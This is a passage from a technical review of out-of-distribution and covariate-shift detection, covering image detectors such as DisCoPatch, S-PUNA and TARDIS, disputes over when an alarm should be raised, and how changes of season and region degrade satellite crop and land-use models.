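The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts whatever affects all classes alike, which can include a change of style. The subtraction lowered detection performance by 13 points on ImageNet-R but made almost no difference on ImageNet-C.

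### Slight changes are detectable with training

Gabetni and colleagues also trained a small network on the transformer's middle-layer activations, using labelled examples of both ordinary and shifted images. It reached an AUROC of 0.97 on ImageNet-V2, and 0.88 with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer. An AUROC of 0.97 requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.76 between the ordinary and shifted images, so overlap alone cannot explain why post-hoc methods fail on ImageNet-V2.

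A second trained detector, *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025), works without any examples of the shift. It trains two networks against each other on small patches cut from normal images. The first network compresses and rebuilds each patch, and also generates new patches from random noise. The second, the discriminator, learns to tell real patches from rebuilt and generated ones. As the first network's patches become more realistic, the discriminator has to detect smaller flaws. Rebuilt patches tend to lack fine detail, so the discriminator learns how much fine detail a normal image has.

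Only the discriminator runs in use. It cuts the image under test into patches and processes them as one batch, normalising each activation $x_i$ by the batch's own mean and standard deviation:

$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i - \mu_B}{\sigma_B} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are constants learned in training. Deployed networks normally use a mean and standard deviation stored during training. DisCoPatch instead computes them from patches of a single image, so they describe only that image.

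In tests by Gabetni and colleagues, DisCoPatch did better on the near sets than on ImageNet-R. It scored 0.91 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.93 on GenImage, but 0.72 on ImageNet-R.

Gabetni and colleagues describe DisCoPatch as supervised and say it needs labelled examples of the shift. Caetano and colleagues call it unsupervised, and the training procedure supports this, since all the "abnormal" examples come from DisCoPatch's own generator. On ImageNet-C, Caetano and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.955, while Gabetni and colleagues measured 0.78. A gap that large suggests the set-ups differed, perhaps in image size or choice of corruptions.

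### Learning from an unlabelled pool

An operator rarely has labelled examples of a shift but often has a store of recent images, some of them shifted. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a detector from such a pool together with a set of images known to be normal. Let $\pi$ be the share of normal images in the pool, and $\ell$ the loss for failing to flag an image. The loss on the shifted images follows by subtraction:

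$$(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{shifted}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\ell] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}[\ell]$$

Suppose half the pool is normal, and a detector flags 20% of the known normal images and 50% of the pool. The pool's normal half accounts for 10 of those 50 percentage points, and the shifted half accounts for the other 40. The detector must therefore be flagging 80% of the shifted images, which we can calculate without labelling any of them.

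When normal and shifted images look alike, this calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and sampling noise can swamp the result. Gabetni and colleagues therefore designed S-PUNA, which identifies the shifted images in the pool a few at a time:

1. Pass all the images through the transformer and keep the activations from its sixth block. Measure how far each pool image lies from the nearest normal training images. Provisionally label the 30 closest pool images "normal" and the 30 farthest "shifted".
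2. For every other pool image, compute its average distance to the 100 nearest members of each group. Subtract the distance to the normal group from the distance to the shifted group.
3. Add the 1,500 images with the highest results to the normal group and the 1,500 with the lowest to the shifted group. Repeat from step 2.
4. Stop when the shifted group's spectral entropy falls.
5. Train a small network on the two groups, and use it to score new images.

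Spectral entropy measures how evenly a group's variance is spread over the directions of feature space. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

The stopping rule is based on the claim that stray normal images stretch the shifted group towards the normal one, which concentrates its variance in one direction and lowers $H$. This is true if the shifted images vary equally in all directions, but Gabetni and colleagues are wrong to state it for any pattern of variation. Suppose both groups have a variance of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and their centres lie 3 units apart along the second. If normal images make up a tenth of the shifted group, its variance along the second direction rises to 1.81. This spreads the variance more evenly, so $H$ rises from 0.30 to 0.43. The rule may still work on real features,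 but the proof does not guarantee it.

| Method | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 14 post-hoc methods | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.871 | 0.797 |
| DisCoPatch | 0.906 | 0.929 | 0.720 | 0.777 |
| Dist-PU, an earlier positive-unlabelled method | 0.776 | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.998 |
| S-PUNA | 0.964 | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| Network trained on labelled examples | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.979 | 0.999 |

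S-PUNA nearly matches the network that had labels. It averages 0.98 on the near sets, almost as high as its 0.99 on the far ones. With features from block 11, close to the end of the transformer, it still averaged 0.97 over the four sets, so no set can have scored below 0.88. The late features therefore contain enough information to detect even ImageNet-V2. Post-hoc methods that use late features probably fail because they have no information about which differences to detect.

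These results depend on a large pool with many shifted images. For ImageNet, the pool held 7,000 normal and 7,000 shifted images, in addition to a separate set of 1,000 images known to be normal. S-PUNA adds the same number of images to each group in every round, which suits an evenly mixed pool. When only 5% of the pool was shifted, the average AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.92. An operator would have few shifted images early in a gradual change, when a warning is most useful.

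The method is also sensitive to the size of its starting groups. Beginning with 100 images in each group instead of 30 reduced the AUROC on ImageNet-V2 from 0.96 to 0.50. Gabetni and colleagues explain that a larger starting group contains more wrong labels, which then spread. An operator with no labelled examples of the shift would struggle to discover that 100 was the wrong setting.

Finally, the pool has to contain the kind of shift the detector will later encounter. The next table shows the AUROC when S-PUNA was trained on one altered set and tested on another.

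| Pool contained | Tested on ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | – | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GenImage | 0.90 | – | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.79 | 0.87 | – | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.71 | – |

The detector trained on corruptions transferred worst. On GenImage, it did worse than the best post-hoc method, which used no pool. This is a problem for anyone planning to train a detector on simulated faults, since artificial corruptions are the easiest shifts to produce in quantity.

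### What the trained detectors may be picking up

A viewer would have trouble telling ImageNet-V2 photographs from the original ImageNet ones, which were collected about a decade earlier. A network that is shown one picture from each set and correctly identifies which is which 97% of the time may be using something other than what the pictures show.

One candidate is the way the files were made, including the camera, the resizing and the compression. The transfer results are consistent with this. A detector trained on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2 recognised computer-generated pictures with an AUROC of 0.91, and one trained on the computer-generated pictures recognised the ImageNet-V2 photographs almost as well. The two sets look little alike, but both differ from ImageNet in how and when people produced the files. DisCoPatch, which learns from flaws in fine detail, also did best on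 these two sets.

The results on TinyImageNet support the same conclusion. Its pictures are only 64 pixels wide, and Gabetni and colleagues compared them with ImageNet-V2 photographs of the same 200 classes. S-PUNA, without its final network, separated the two sets perfectly. The content of the ImageNet-V2 photographs was no more unusual, but they may have kept more detail, and that difference in sharpness would explain the result. Resizing and recompressing both sets in the same way before the test would show whether sharpness was the cause.

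Lee and Kang found something similar for new classes, where fitted detectors had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Recognising the source can be useful under covariate shift, since an operator may well want to know that a supplier has changed its compression settings. But the operator can learn little from such an alarm about whether the classifier's labels are still right.

### Three rules for when to raise an alarm

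Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with a familiar object in an unfamiliar style. Yang and colleagues propose full-spectrum detection, in which the detector should accept the image. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, want the detector to flag the image only if the classifier in use gets it wrong. Gabetni and colleagues want to detect the change of appearance itself, as a task alongside detecting new classes.

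| Image | Full-spectrum | Averly and Chao | Gabetni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo of a dog, labelled correctly | accept | accept | accept |
| Ordinary photo of a dog, labelled wrongly | accept | flag | accept |
| Sketch of a dog, labelled correctly | accept | accept | flag |
| Sketch of a dog, labelled wrongly | accept | flag | flag |
| Photo of an object from a new class | flag | flag | flag |

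Averly and Chao point out that their rule includes the other two as special cases. It would become full-spectrum detection if the classifier labelled every familiar object correctly in any style. It would flag every change of appearance if the classifier were always right on ordinary photographs and always wrong on changed ones. Real classifiers fall between these two cases.

### Accepting a new appearance

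The best argument for full-spectrum detection is that machine learning aims to produce models that work beyond their training data. If a detector rejects every image that looks different, making the classifier better at handling such images has no practical benefit. A diagnostic tool, for example, would be of little use if it refused all images from another hospital's machine. One of the three benchmarks that Yang and colleagues built covers this case. A model learns to recognise COVID-19 in about 5,000 chest X-rays from one Spanish region and then receives X-rays from other sources, including a hospital in Hannover. The benchmark counts these as normal, and the detector should flag only other kinds of image, such as X-rays of hands or CT scans.

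Existing scores cope badly with this task. On a benchmark with handwritten digits as training data, Yang and colleagues found that the energy score could not separate digits in new styles from pictures of other things. Their own score, SEM, tries to remove the influence of style:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability density of the network's top-layer features, which reflect both content and style. $p(x_n)$ is the density of the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer channel, which mostly reflect style. A high SEM means familiar content. Suppose a familiar digit in a strange style and a new symbol in a familiar style both have $\log p(x) = -40$. If $\log p(x_n)$ is −25 for the strange style and −5 for the familiar one, subtracting it gives the digit an SEM of −15 and the symbol an SEM of −35, so SEM separates two inputs that have the same $\log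 p(x)$.

Yang and colleagues report clear gains over earlier scores on all three benchmarks. But the formula assumes that content and style are independent, and often they are not. In a picture of a dog, for example, snow is part of the style, but it also makes the dog more likely to be a husky than a greyhound.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty on a larger scale. They kept the same new classes but added images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 to those counted as normal. SHE, one of the scores in the table, compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

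| Detector (ResNet-50) | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| GradNorm | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| SHE | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Most methods lost more than 10 points on the near sets. MOS, which sorts the classes into broad groups before choosing among them, lost the least, falling from 0.73 to 0.66. The best full-spectrum score on the near sets was 0.70, from SHE on a network trained with AugMix, which blends distorted copies of each training image. AugMix raised SHE's score by 8 points, so training the classifier to handle odd-looking images also helped this detector handle them.

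These averages conceal how badly the detectors handle the changed images. The normal side contains 45,000 ordinary photographs and about 50,000 changed ones, and an AUROC over a mixed group is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. For the softmax score, the AUROC $a$ of new classes against changed images alone therefore satisfies

$$0.608 = \frac{45}{95}\times 0.760 + \frac{50}{95}\times a$$

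which gives $a \approx 0.47$. The softmax score ranked familiar objects in a new style as slightly more unusual than objects from new classes.

The same calculation shows a drawback of the full-spectrum rule. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76% on ordinary photographs to 54% on the enlarged set, which implies an accuracy of about 35% on the changed images. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all the changed images, so the user would receive wrong labels for about two thirds of them without warning.

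In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) counted photographs of household objects taken from unusual angles as normal and found that most methods did noticeably worse. Their own detector breaks an object into parts, then checks whether each part looks right and whether the parts fit together. They report that it stayed competitive, but it processes only 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for a simple CLIP-based score.

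*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results from the full-spectrum test on ImageNet for several methods that reshape activations. A version of ASH performed best, and the paper's own method did about as well as the rest.

### Flagging only the classifier's mistakes

Averly and Chao start from what a user wants to know, which is whether to trust a label. Their target for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ depends on the classifier $f$:

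$$z = \begin{cases} +1 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ -1 \text{ (flag)} & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

An image from a new class always gets −1, but a sketch of a dog may get +1 with one classifier and −1 with another.

To show why the classifier matters, they set a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied it to four changed sets. Each cell below gives the share of images the classifier labelled correctly, then the share the detector accepted. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong with high confidence.

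| Classifier | ImageNet-V2 | Sketches | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72% / 94% | 24% / 66% | 36% / 72% | 0% / 82% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 60% / 95% | 36% / 78% | 61% / 92% | 23% / 90% |
| CLIP with a large transformer | 76% / 95% | 60% / 87% | 88% / 96% | 71% / 91% |

The first classifier labels 36% of ImageNet-R correctly and the third labels 88% correctly, so no fixed rule of rejecting or accepting every image suits both. Rejecting them all would discard mostly correct labels from the third classifier, and accepting them all would let through mostly wrong labels from the first. The table also gives a reason to distrust the softmax score, which accepted 82% of the ImageNet-A photographs although the ResNet-50 got every one of them wrong.

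Even so, the softmax score was generally the best of the five methods at separating a classifier's correct labels from its mistakes, on both ordinary and changed images. Averly and Chao find this unsurprising, because training pushes the softmax probabilities towards correct classification. No method was consistently best on new classes.

They also suggest a different way to set the threshold. The usual choice lets 95% of all normal images pass, including those the classifier gets wrong. If the 95% is counted only over normal images the classifier labels correctly, the threshold can be stricter, because mislabelled images tend to have less normal scores. All five methods then caught more new classes, and the softmax score improved the most. The extra normal images rejected were mostly ones the classifier had mislabelled.

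Averly and Chao further conclude that the more accurate a classifier is on changed images, the easier it is to separate its right and wrong labels. Part of this result follows from the way they measured it. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted images that are correct (precision, $P$) with the share of correct images that the detector accepts (recall, $R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

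A detector that accepts every input has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy. Its F1 score therefore rises with the classifier's accuracy, even though the detector does nothing. The score is 0.39 if the classifier is right 24% of the time and 0.94 if it is right 88% of the time.

Their rule also has drawbacks. Retraining the classifier changes which images should trigger an alarm, so results for one model may not carry over to the next. The rule counts a lucky guess as a success. And if a camera is slowly losing focus, a detector that follows the rule perfectly raises no alarm until the classifier starts to mislabel images.

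### Do newer detectors react to new classes or to appearance?

Researchers usually present a new detector as better at finding new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (*ImageNet-OOD*, 2023) suspected that newer detectors were mainly reacting to differences in appearance between datasets. To check, they needed images of new classes that looked as much like ImageNet's images as possible.

They took candidates from ImageNet-21K, which was collected by the same procedure as ImageNet. They removed any class that contains a known class or belongs to one, such as "frozen dessert", which contains "ice cream". They also dropped pairs that people cannot tell apart, such as violin and viola, and all living things, which are organized inconsistently in the category tree behind the labels. After 20 hours of manual selection and 6 hours of review, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

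Their main comparison used these new classes and the familiar classes of ImageNet-R. They divided each collection into 100 groups by the images' distance from their nearest ImageNet neighbours. They measured distance with a separate network trained on other photographs without labels. At equal distances, newer detectors such as energy, ViM and ReAct responded more strongly to familiar objects in a new style than to new objects in a familiar style.

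Two smaller checks support this. Zooming in on an ordinary photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's label unchanged but made ViM and ReAct rank the image as far more unusual. The detectors also reacted strongly to changes in appearance when attached to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about classes.

When images are matched by distance, the choice of network might change which images count as equally far away. But Gabetni and colleagues report similar results for ImageNet-R, where ReAct, GEN and ViM beat the softmax score by 14 to 20 points. These detectors had no such advantage on ImageNet-V2, and only GEN was clearly ahead on ImageNet-C. The newer detectors seem more sensitive to artistic style than to changes of appearance in general.

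Across nine detectors and 13 networks, newer methods were hardly better than the softmax score at finding the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky attribute the newer methods' gains on older benchmarks to misclassified normal images. The softmax score often flags these images, which counts as a false alarm in a test for new classes. Newer methods flag fewer of them, so their AUROC rises even if they catch no more new classes. Averly and Chao's rule counts letting those images pass as an error, which helps explain why the softmax score does so well under that rule.

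### Reporting the change itself

Gabetni and colleagues accept that appearance should ideally not affect a classifier's predictions, but they argue that the operator should still pay attention to changes in appearance. In finance, health care and sensor systems, a gradual change in the inputs can be an early sign that predictions are about to become unreliable. In some tasks, the goal is to detect the change itself, as when checking whether a picture came from an image generator.

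On photographs, S-PUNA learned to separate driving scenes in normal conditions from scenes in bad weather or poor light, with an AUROC of 0.83. It also cleaned a training set in which three quarters of the images were corrupted. A classifier trained on the corrupted set reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for one trained on clean images. Removing the images that S-PUNA flagged raised accuracy to 85.8%.

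A detector that flags changes of appearance raises alarms for many images that the classifier handles well. If it flagged every picture in ImageNet-V2, 72 of every 100 alarms would be for images that Averly and Chao's ResNet-50 labels correctly. Caetano and colleagues try to limit this by treating some variation in appearance as normal and only substantial changes as out-of-distribution, but someone still has to decide how large a change counts as substantial.

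An alarm would be more informative if it identified what had changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that even covariate shifts differ in the risks they bring and the remedies they need. For example, noise might require a filter, while a new style might require more training data.

Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag a change of appearance. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C as shifts that a detector should catch, while the full-spectrum test in *OpenOOD v1.5* counts the same images as normal. A detector that became more sensitive to paintings of dogs would rank higher on the first test and lower on the second.

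### The same dispute in text

Researchers found a similar split in text. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguished a semantic shift from a background shift, in which the style or subject of the text changes but the labels still apply. For example, a model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews faces a background shift when it receives restaurant reviews. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, detectors based on the probability a language model assigns to the text were better at catching background shifts, while those based on the classifier's confidence were better at catching semantic shifts.

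Later work made large changes of subject easy to detect. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured distances between features in language models that had not been fine-tuned on the task. Detection was nearly perfect when the new text came from a different domain, and better than with fine-tuned models. As with images, features that had not been specialised for telling classes apart kept more of the information needed to detect a change of source.

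## What do changes of season and region do to satellite models?

A satellite model usually loses some accuracy in a new year or in another part of the same country, and it can fail almost completely on another continent. Part of the loss occurs because familiar kinds of land look different, and the rest because the same image can have a different correct label elsewhere. For example, a green field in May is wheat in one region and maize in another. Detectors recognised many of these shifts in tests, but in the one global trial, a detector's scores were only weakly related to the model's accuracy.

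### Causes of seasonal and regional shift

Some causes of shift, such as a low sun, wet soil or local building styles, change only the inputs. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of houses in the United States and Egypt, which are the same kind of object but differ in architecture, planning and surroundings.

Field size also changes the inputs. Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, compared farmland in five US counties with smallholdings in India, mostly in Uttar Pradesh. The median Indian field covered 0.147 hectares, or about 15 pixels in a 10-metre-resolution satellite image. In a field that small, many pixels lie across the edge and mix the colours of two crops. The median US unit covered 36 hectares, though some units combined several neighbouring fields of the same crop.

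A wheat field and a pasture may look almost the same under snow. Their labels are still correct, but a single image may not contain enough information to tell the two apart.

Crop calendars can change the labelling rule itself. Suppose half the fields in a cool region grow wheat and half grow maize. In mid-May, 90% of the wheat fields are green but only 5% of the maize fields, because farmers have just sown the maize. The chance that a green field is wheat is

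$$P(\text{wheat} \mid \text{green}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 95\%$$

In a warmer region, most of the wheat has already ripened and the maize has grown, so 10% of the wheat and 80% of the maize are green. The chance that a green field there is wheat is only 11%. The classes are the same in both regions, but $P(y \mid x)$ differs, so this is not a pure covariate shift.

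A different mix of crops has a similar effect, even if each crop looks the same as before. If wheat covered only 5% of the fields in the cool region, the chance that a green field is wheat would fall from 95% to 49%.

Whether the rule changes also depends on what information the model receives. A single image from mid-May is ambiguous, but a series of images from the whole season, combined with temperature records, may not be. Turkoglu, Ledain and colleagues (2025), in *T³S*, therefore replaced calendar dates with accumulated warmth, measured in growing degree days. A common formula is

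$$G(t) = \sum_{d=1}^{t} \max\left(0,\; \frac{T_{\max,d} + T_{\min,d}}{2} - T_{\text{base}}\right)$$

where $T_{\max,d}$ and $T_{\min,d}$ are the highest and lowest temperatures on day $d$, and $T_{\text{base}}$ is the temperature below which the crop barely grows. With a base of 10°C, ten days averaging 20°C count as much as twenty days averaging 15°C. Images with the same total should show a crop at about the same stage of growth, whatever the date. Turkoglu and colleagues report that this consistently improved crop classification across years and regions.

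Besides temperature, changes in farm management also shift crop calendars from year to year, even within one country, as *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025) points out. Measurements of accumulated warmth don't show whether a farmer sowed three weeks late.

### Later years and different regions in WILDS

The satellite land-use task in *WILDS* was an early large test of how models handle changes in both time and region. A model must classify each high-resolution image as one of 62 kinds of building or land use. Koh and colleagues trained a network on 76,863 images from before 2013, then tested it on images of other locations, some from the same period and some from 2016 onwards.

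| Region | Accuracy before 2013 | Accuracy from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% |

Average accuracy fell by less than 7 points, but accuracy in Africa fell by 37 points. Worst-region accuracy, the benchmark's main measure, fell from 58.3% to 32.3%. The model had been unusually accurate on African images from before 2013, so neither the region nor its small number of training images is enough to explain the failure. The failure appeared only when the region and the period changed together.

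Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more than other regions over these years. They also found that the mix of labels was different there, with fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes. Across the whole dataset, they found no change that large in the mix between the earlier and later periods, but the mix could still have changed within Africa.

Most of the average loss on later images came from a lack of recent training examples rather than from the images being harder to classify. Another model, trained on the same number of images but with half of them from 2013 or later, had an average accuracy of 57.4% on the later test images and a worst-region accuracy of 48.6%. The gap between regions also shrank but did not close.

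Three training methods designed to cope with differences between groups of data had worst-region accuracy between 30.0% and 31.7%, slightly below that of ordinary training.

A second satellite task in *WILDS* tests models on countries absent from the training data. The model estimates household wealth from an image, and its score is the correlation between its estimates and survey results in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower. The correlation was 0.45 for new countries and 0.60 when the training data included some images from those countries.

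Researchers still use the land-use task. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), for example, reports both the average accuracy across regions and the accuracy in the worst region. But the original results come from an older kind of network that was first trained on ordinary photographs.

### Foundation models in new years, counties and continents

A geospatial foundation model is a network trained, mostly without labels, on a very large archive of satellite data. Users then adapt it to their own tasks. AlphaEarth Foundations, from Google DeepMind, condenses a year of observations of each 10-metre square into 64 numbers, called an embedding. The observations include optical and radar images and climate records.

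Goyal and colleagues trained crop classifiers on these embeddings and on simpler features. One simpler set used NDVI, a greenness index, and another described each field's seasonal cycle with a smooth wave ("harmonic" features). Their main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual crops.

| Test | AlphaEarth | NDVI | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same US fields, two later years | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
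| A US county left out of training | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Trained in the US, tested in India | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Trained in India, tested in the US | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because they cover different crops. The county test used up to four crops, while the tests between continents used maize, rice and wheat. On those three crops, the embeddings scored 0.98 within the US and 0.83 within India, so the collapse between continents does not mean the crops are inherently hard to separate.

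In the run that the paper examined in detail, the US-trained model labelled 96% of the Indian fields as maize, and the India-trained model labelled every US field as wheat. A model that gives every field the same label cannot have an average F1 above 1/3 across three crops, because its F1 is zero for the two crops it never predicts.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the embeddings encode features of the local landscape. Their set-up also changed several other things. They averaged each Indian embedding over a square of 2.56 hectares, ten times the area of the average field, so it mostly described neighbouring land. The Indian crops grew from late 2020 to April 2021, but the embeddings covered the calendar year 2021, so an embedding labelled "wheat" described the second half of the wheat season and the eight months after it.

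The score also depended on the classifier. For transfer from the US to India, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.35 across four classifiers. On average, the embeddings still did worse than NDVI in both directions.

The results with a few local labels suggest that the labelling rule had changed. A classifier trained on only 50 labelled Indian fields per crop scored 0.64, but adding the same fields to the US training data gave 0.50. On US fields, the score was 0.97 with US labels alone and 0.92 with the Indian data included. The extra examples should have done little harm if similar embeddings corresponded to the same crop on both continents, but they would do harm if those embeddings corresponded to different crops.

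More varied training data helped within the US. The score on a left-out county rose from 0.49 with one training county to 0.83 with four.

The same study also found that old labels can lower accuracy figures for crop maps. Farmers rotate crops, so a field's 2019 label matched the crop actually grown in only 59.5% of the yearly records. Using the 2019 label for every year lowered the score on left-out counties from 0.83 to 0.51, a drop that an operator could easily mistake for the effect of a regional shift.

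The second concerns random test splits. A classifier given only each field's county, with no imagery, scored 0.71 on the three crops, because 98% of the US rice fields were in one county and 96% of the wheat fields in another. Models can use this kind of shortcut to score well on a random split. *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) recommends choosing the test split to match the intended use, for example by leaving out whole regions or periods.

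The small loss over time may not be typical either. *SwissCrop25* (Lauber et al., 2026) reports that crop models often lose substantial accuracy from one year to the next. The AlphaEarth test used the same fields in both periods, so the training data already covered their soil and surroundings. However, *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* also found AlphaEarth fairly stable over time, in a test that used US data from 2023 for training and data from 2017 and 2020 for evaluation.

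Pretraining on the whole world does not guarantee good results everywhere. In *MMEarth-Bench*, Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) adapted eight pretrained models to five tasks using labels from every continent except Africa. The tasks were to estimate plant biomass, three soil properties and the presence of mammal species. On every task except biomass, the models did significantly worse in Africa than on held-out images from the rest of the world.

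A network with no pretraining but with access to all 12 kinds of data in the benchmark ranked fourth overall in Africa. Gordon and colleagues suggest that adapting a model to the rest of the world may erase some of what it had learned about Africa. African soils might also be harder for any model to estimate. Training a model with some African labels, as in the mixed test in *WILDS*, would show how much of the gap comes from the shift.

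A model that copes well with one kind of shift may not cope well with another. Doerksen and Kerner (2026) scored geospatial models on several kinds of shift in *EarthShift* and found that none was best on more than two. *When local gains fail to transfer* (2026) similarly reports that improvements on wildfires in one region did not carry over to fires elsewhere.

### Can distance predict the loss?

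Kilometres are a poor guide to how well a model will transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 25 countries in the satellite land-use data and measured the relative loss from using country $s$'s model in country $t$:

$$\Delta_{s,t} = \frac{\text{Acc}_t(M_s) - \text{Acc}_t(M_t)}{\text{Acc}_t(M_t)}$$

If the local model is right 60% of the time and the foreign one 40%, the loss is 33%. Both models are tested on the same images, so a country with difficult images does not automatically produce a large loss.

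They then compared this loss with several measures of distance between countries, all based on optimal transport. This method pairs the items in one collection with those in another so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. Suppose each country has two images, with these distances between them:

| | Image B1 | Image B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image A1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Image A2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

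Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives an average distance of 0.15, and the other pairing gives 0.55. The distance between the countries is therefore 0.15.

For the land-use data, the best predictor of the loss in accuracy was a distance computed from GeoCLIP features, without any satellite images. GeoCLIP is a network that turns a latitude and longitude into features it has learned from geotagged photographs. The rank correlation between this distance and the loss in accuracy was about 0.65 in absolute value. Distance over the Earth's surface was the weakest predictor across the datasets.

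This supports using distance in feature space to judge how near or far a shift is when a model moves to a new country. A correlation of 0.65 leaves many exceptions, so the distance is better for choosing which regions to check first than for predicting accuracy in any one region.

### How TARDIS detects a change of season or region

Ekim and colleagues call their post-hoc detector TARDIS, short for "Test-time Addressing of Distribution Shifts at Scale". Like S-PUNA, it learns from a pool of new images without knowing which of them are shifted. It works in four steps:

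1. Pass some known normal images and some new images through the trained model, and record the activations of one layer. Keep only the largest activation in each channel.
2. Set aside 30% of the images for validation. Sort the rest into $k$ clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each point in the cluster with the nearest centre.
3. If known images make up at least a share $T$ of a cluster, label the whole cluster "normal". Otherwise, label it "shifted". These are surrogate labels, which stand in for true labels that nobody has.
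4. Train a logistic regression to predict the surrogate labels from the activations $z$. It learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and its output is an estimated probability that an image is shifted:

$$g(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

Once trained, the detector needs only this last formula to score a new image.

To choose $k$ and $T$, Ekim and colleagues minimised

$$H + P_{\text{wrong}} - P_{\text{right}}$$

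where $H$ measures how mixed the clusters are, and the other two terms are the shares of known images that the surrogate labels get wrong and right. After some experiments, they fixed $T$ at 0.1 and $k$ at 0.3 times the number of images.

With $T$ at 0.1, the result can depend on how many new images the operator collects. Suppose there are 500 known images and 12,000 new ones, none of them shifted. Known images would make up only 4% of the total, so most clusters would fall below the 10% threshold and TARDIS would wrongly label most of the new images as shifted. The operator needs to keep the two sets reasonably similar in size.

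TARDIS also needs a fair number of new images before it can start, so it cannot assess the first image from an unfamiliar region. Ekim and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an operator would have to repeat the clustering periodically.

### Results on 17 shifts

For EuroSAT, Ekim and colleagues ran the withheld-class tests described earlier and also split Europe at the middle longitude, training on the western half. For xBD, a collection of very detailed images taken before and after disasters, they trained on one event and tested on another. The table gives the AUROC for TARDIS and for an "oracle", the same kind of classifier trained on true labels.

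| Training data | New data | TARDIS | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Nepal flooding | US Midwest flooding | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Santa Rosa wildfire | Woolsey fire | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Woolsey fire | Santa Rosa wildfire | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Hurricane Matthew | Nepal flooding | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Hurricane Matthew | Mexico earthquake | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Portugal wildfire, before and after | The other of the two | 0.95 | 0.99 |
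| Nine EuroSAT classes | Sea or lake | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Forest | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| | Industrial | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| | Pasture | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | Annual crop | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| | Permanent crop | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| | Herbaceous vegetation | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| | Residential | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| | River | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| | Highway | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The surrogate labels worked almost as well as true ones. In 13 of the 17 cases, the difference in AUROC was not statistically significant. The oracle also performed poorly on highways, which suggests that the activations contained little information about them, at least in the layer used for these results.

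The tests were easier than real use in one respect, because all the new images were shifted. Labelling every one of them "shifted" would therefore have given perfect training labels. An operator's pool would normally also contain familiar images, which TARDIS would have to separate from the shifted ones.

There may also be fewer than 17 independent tests. The two California wildfires appear once in each direction with identical results, including the margins of error, but the paper's description of the experiments lists only one direction. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model in the Portuguese test trained on images from before the fire or after it.

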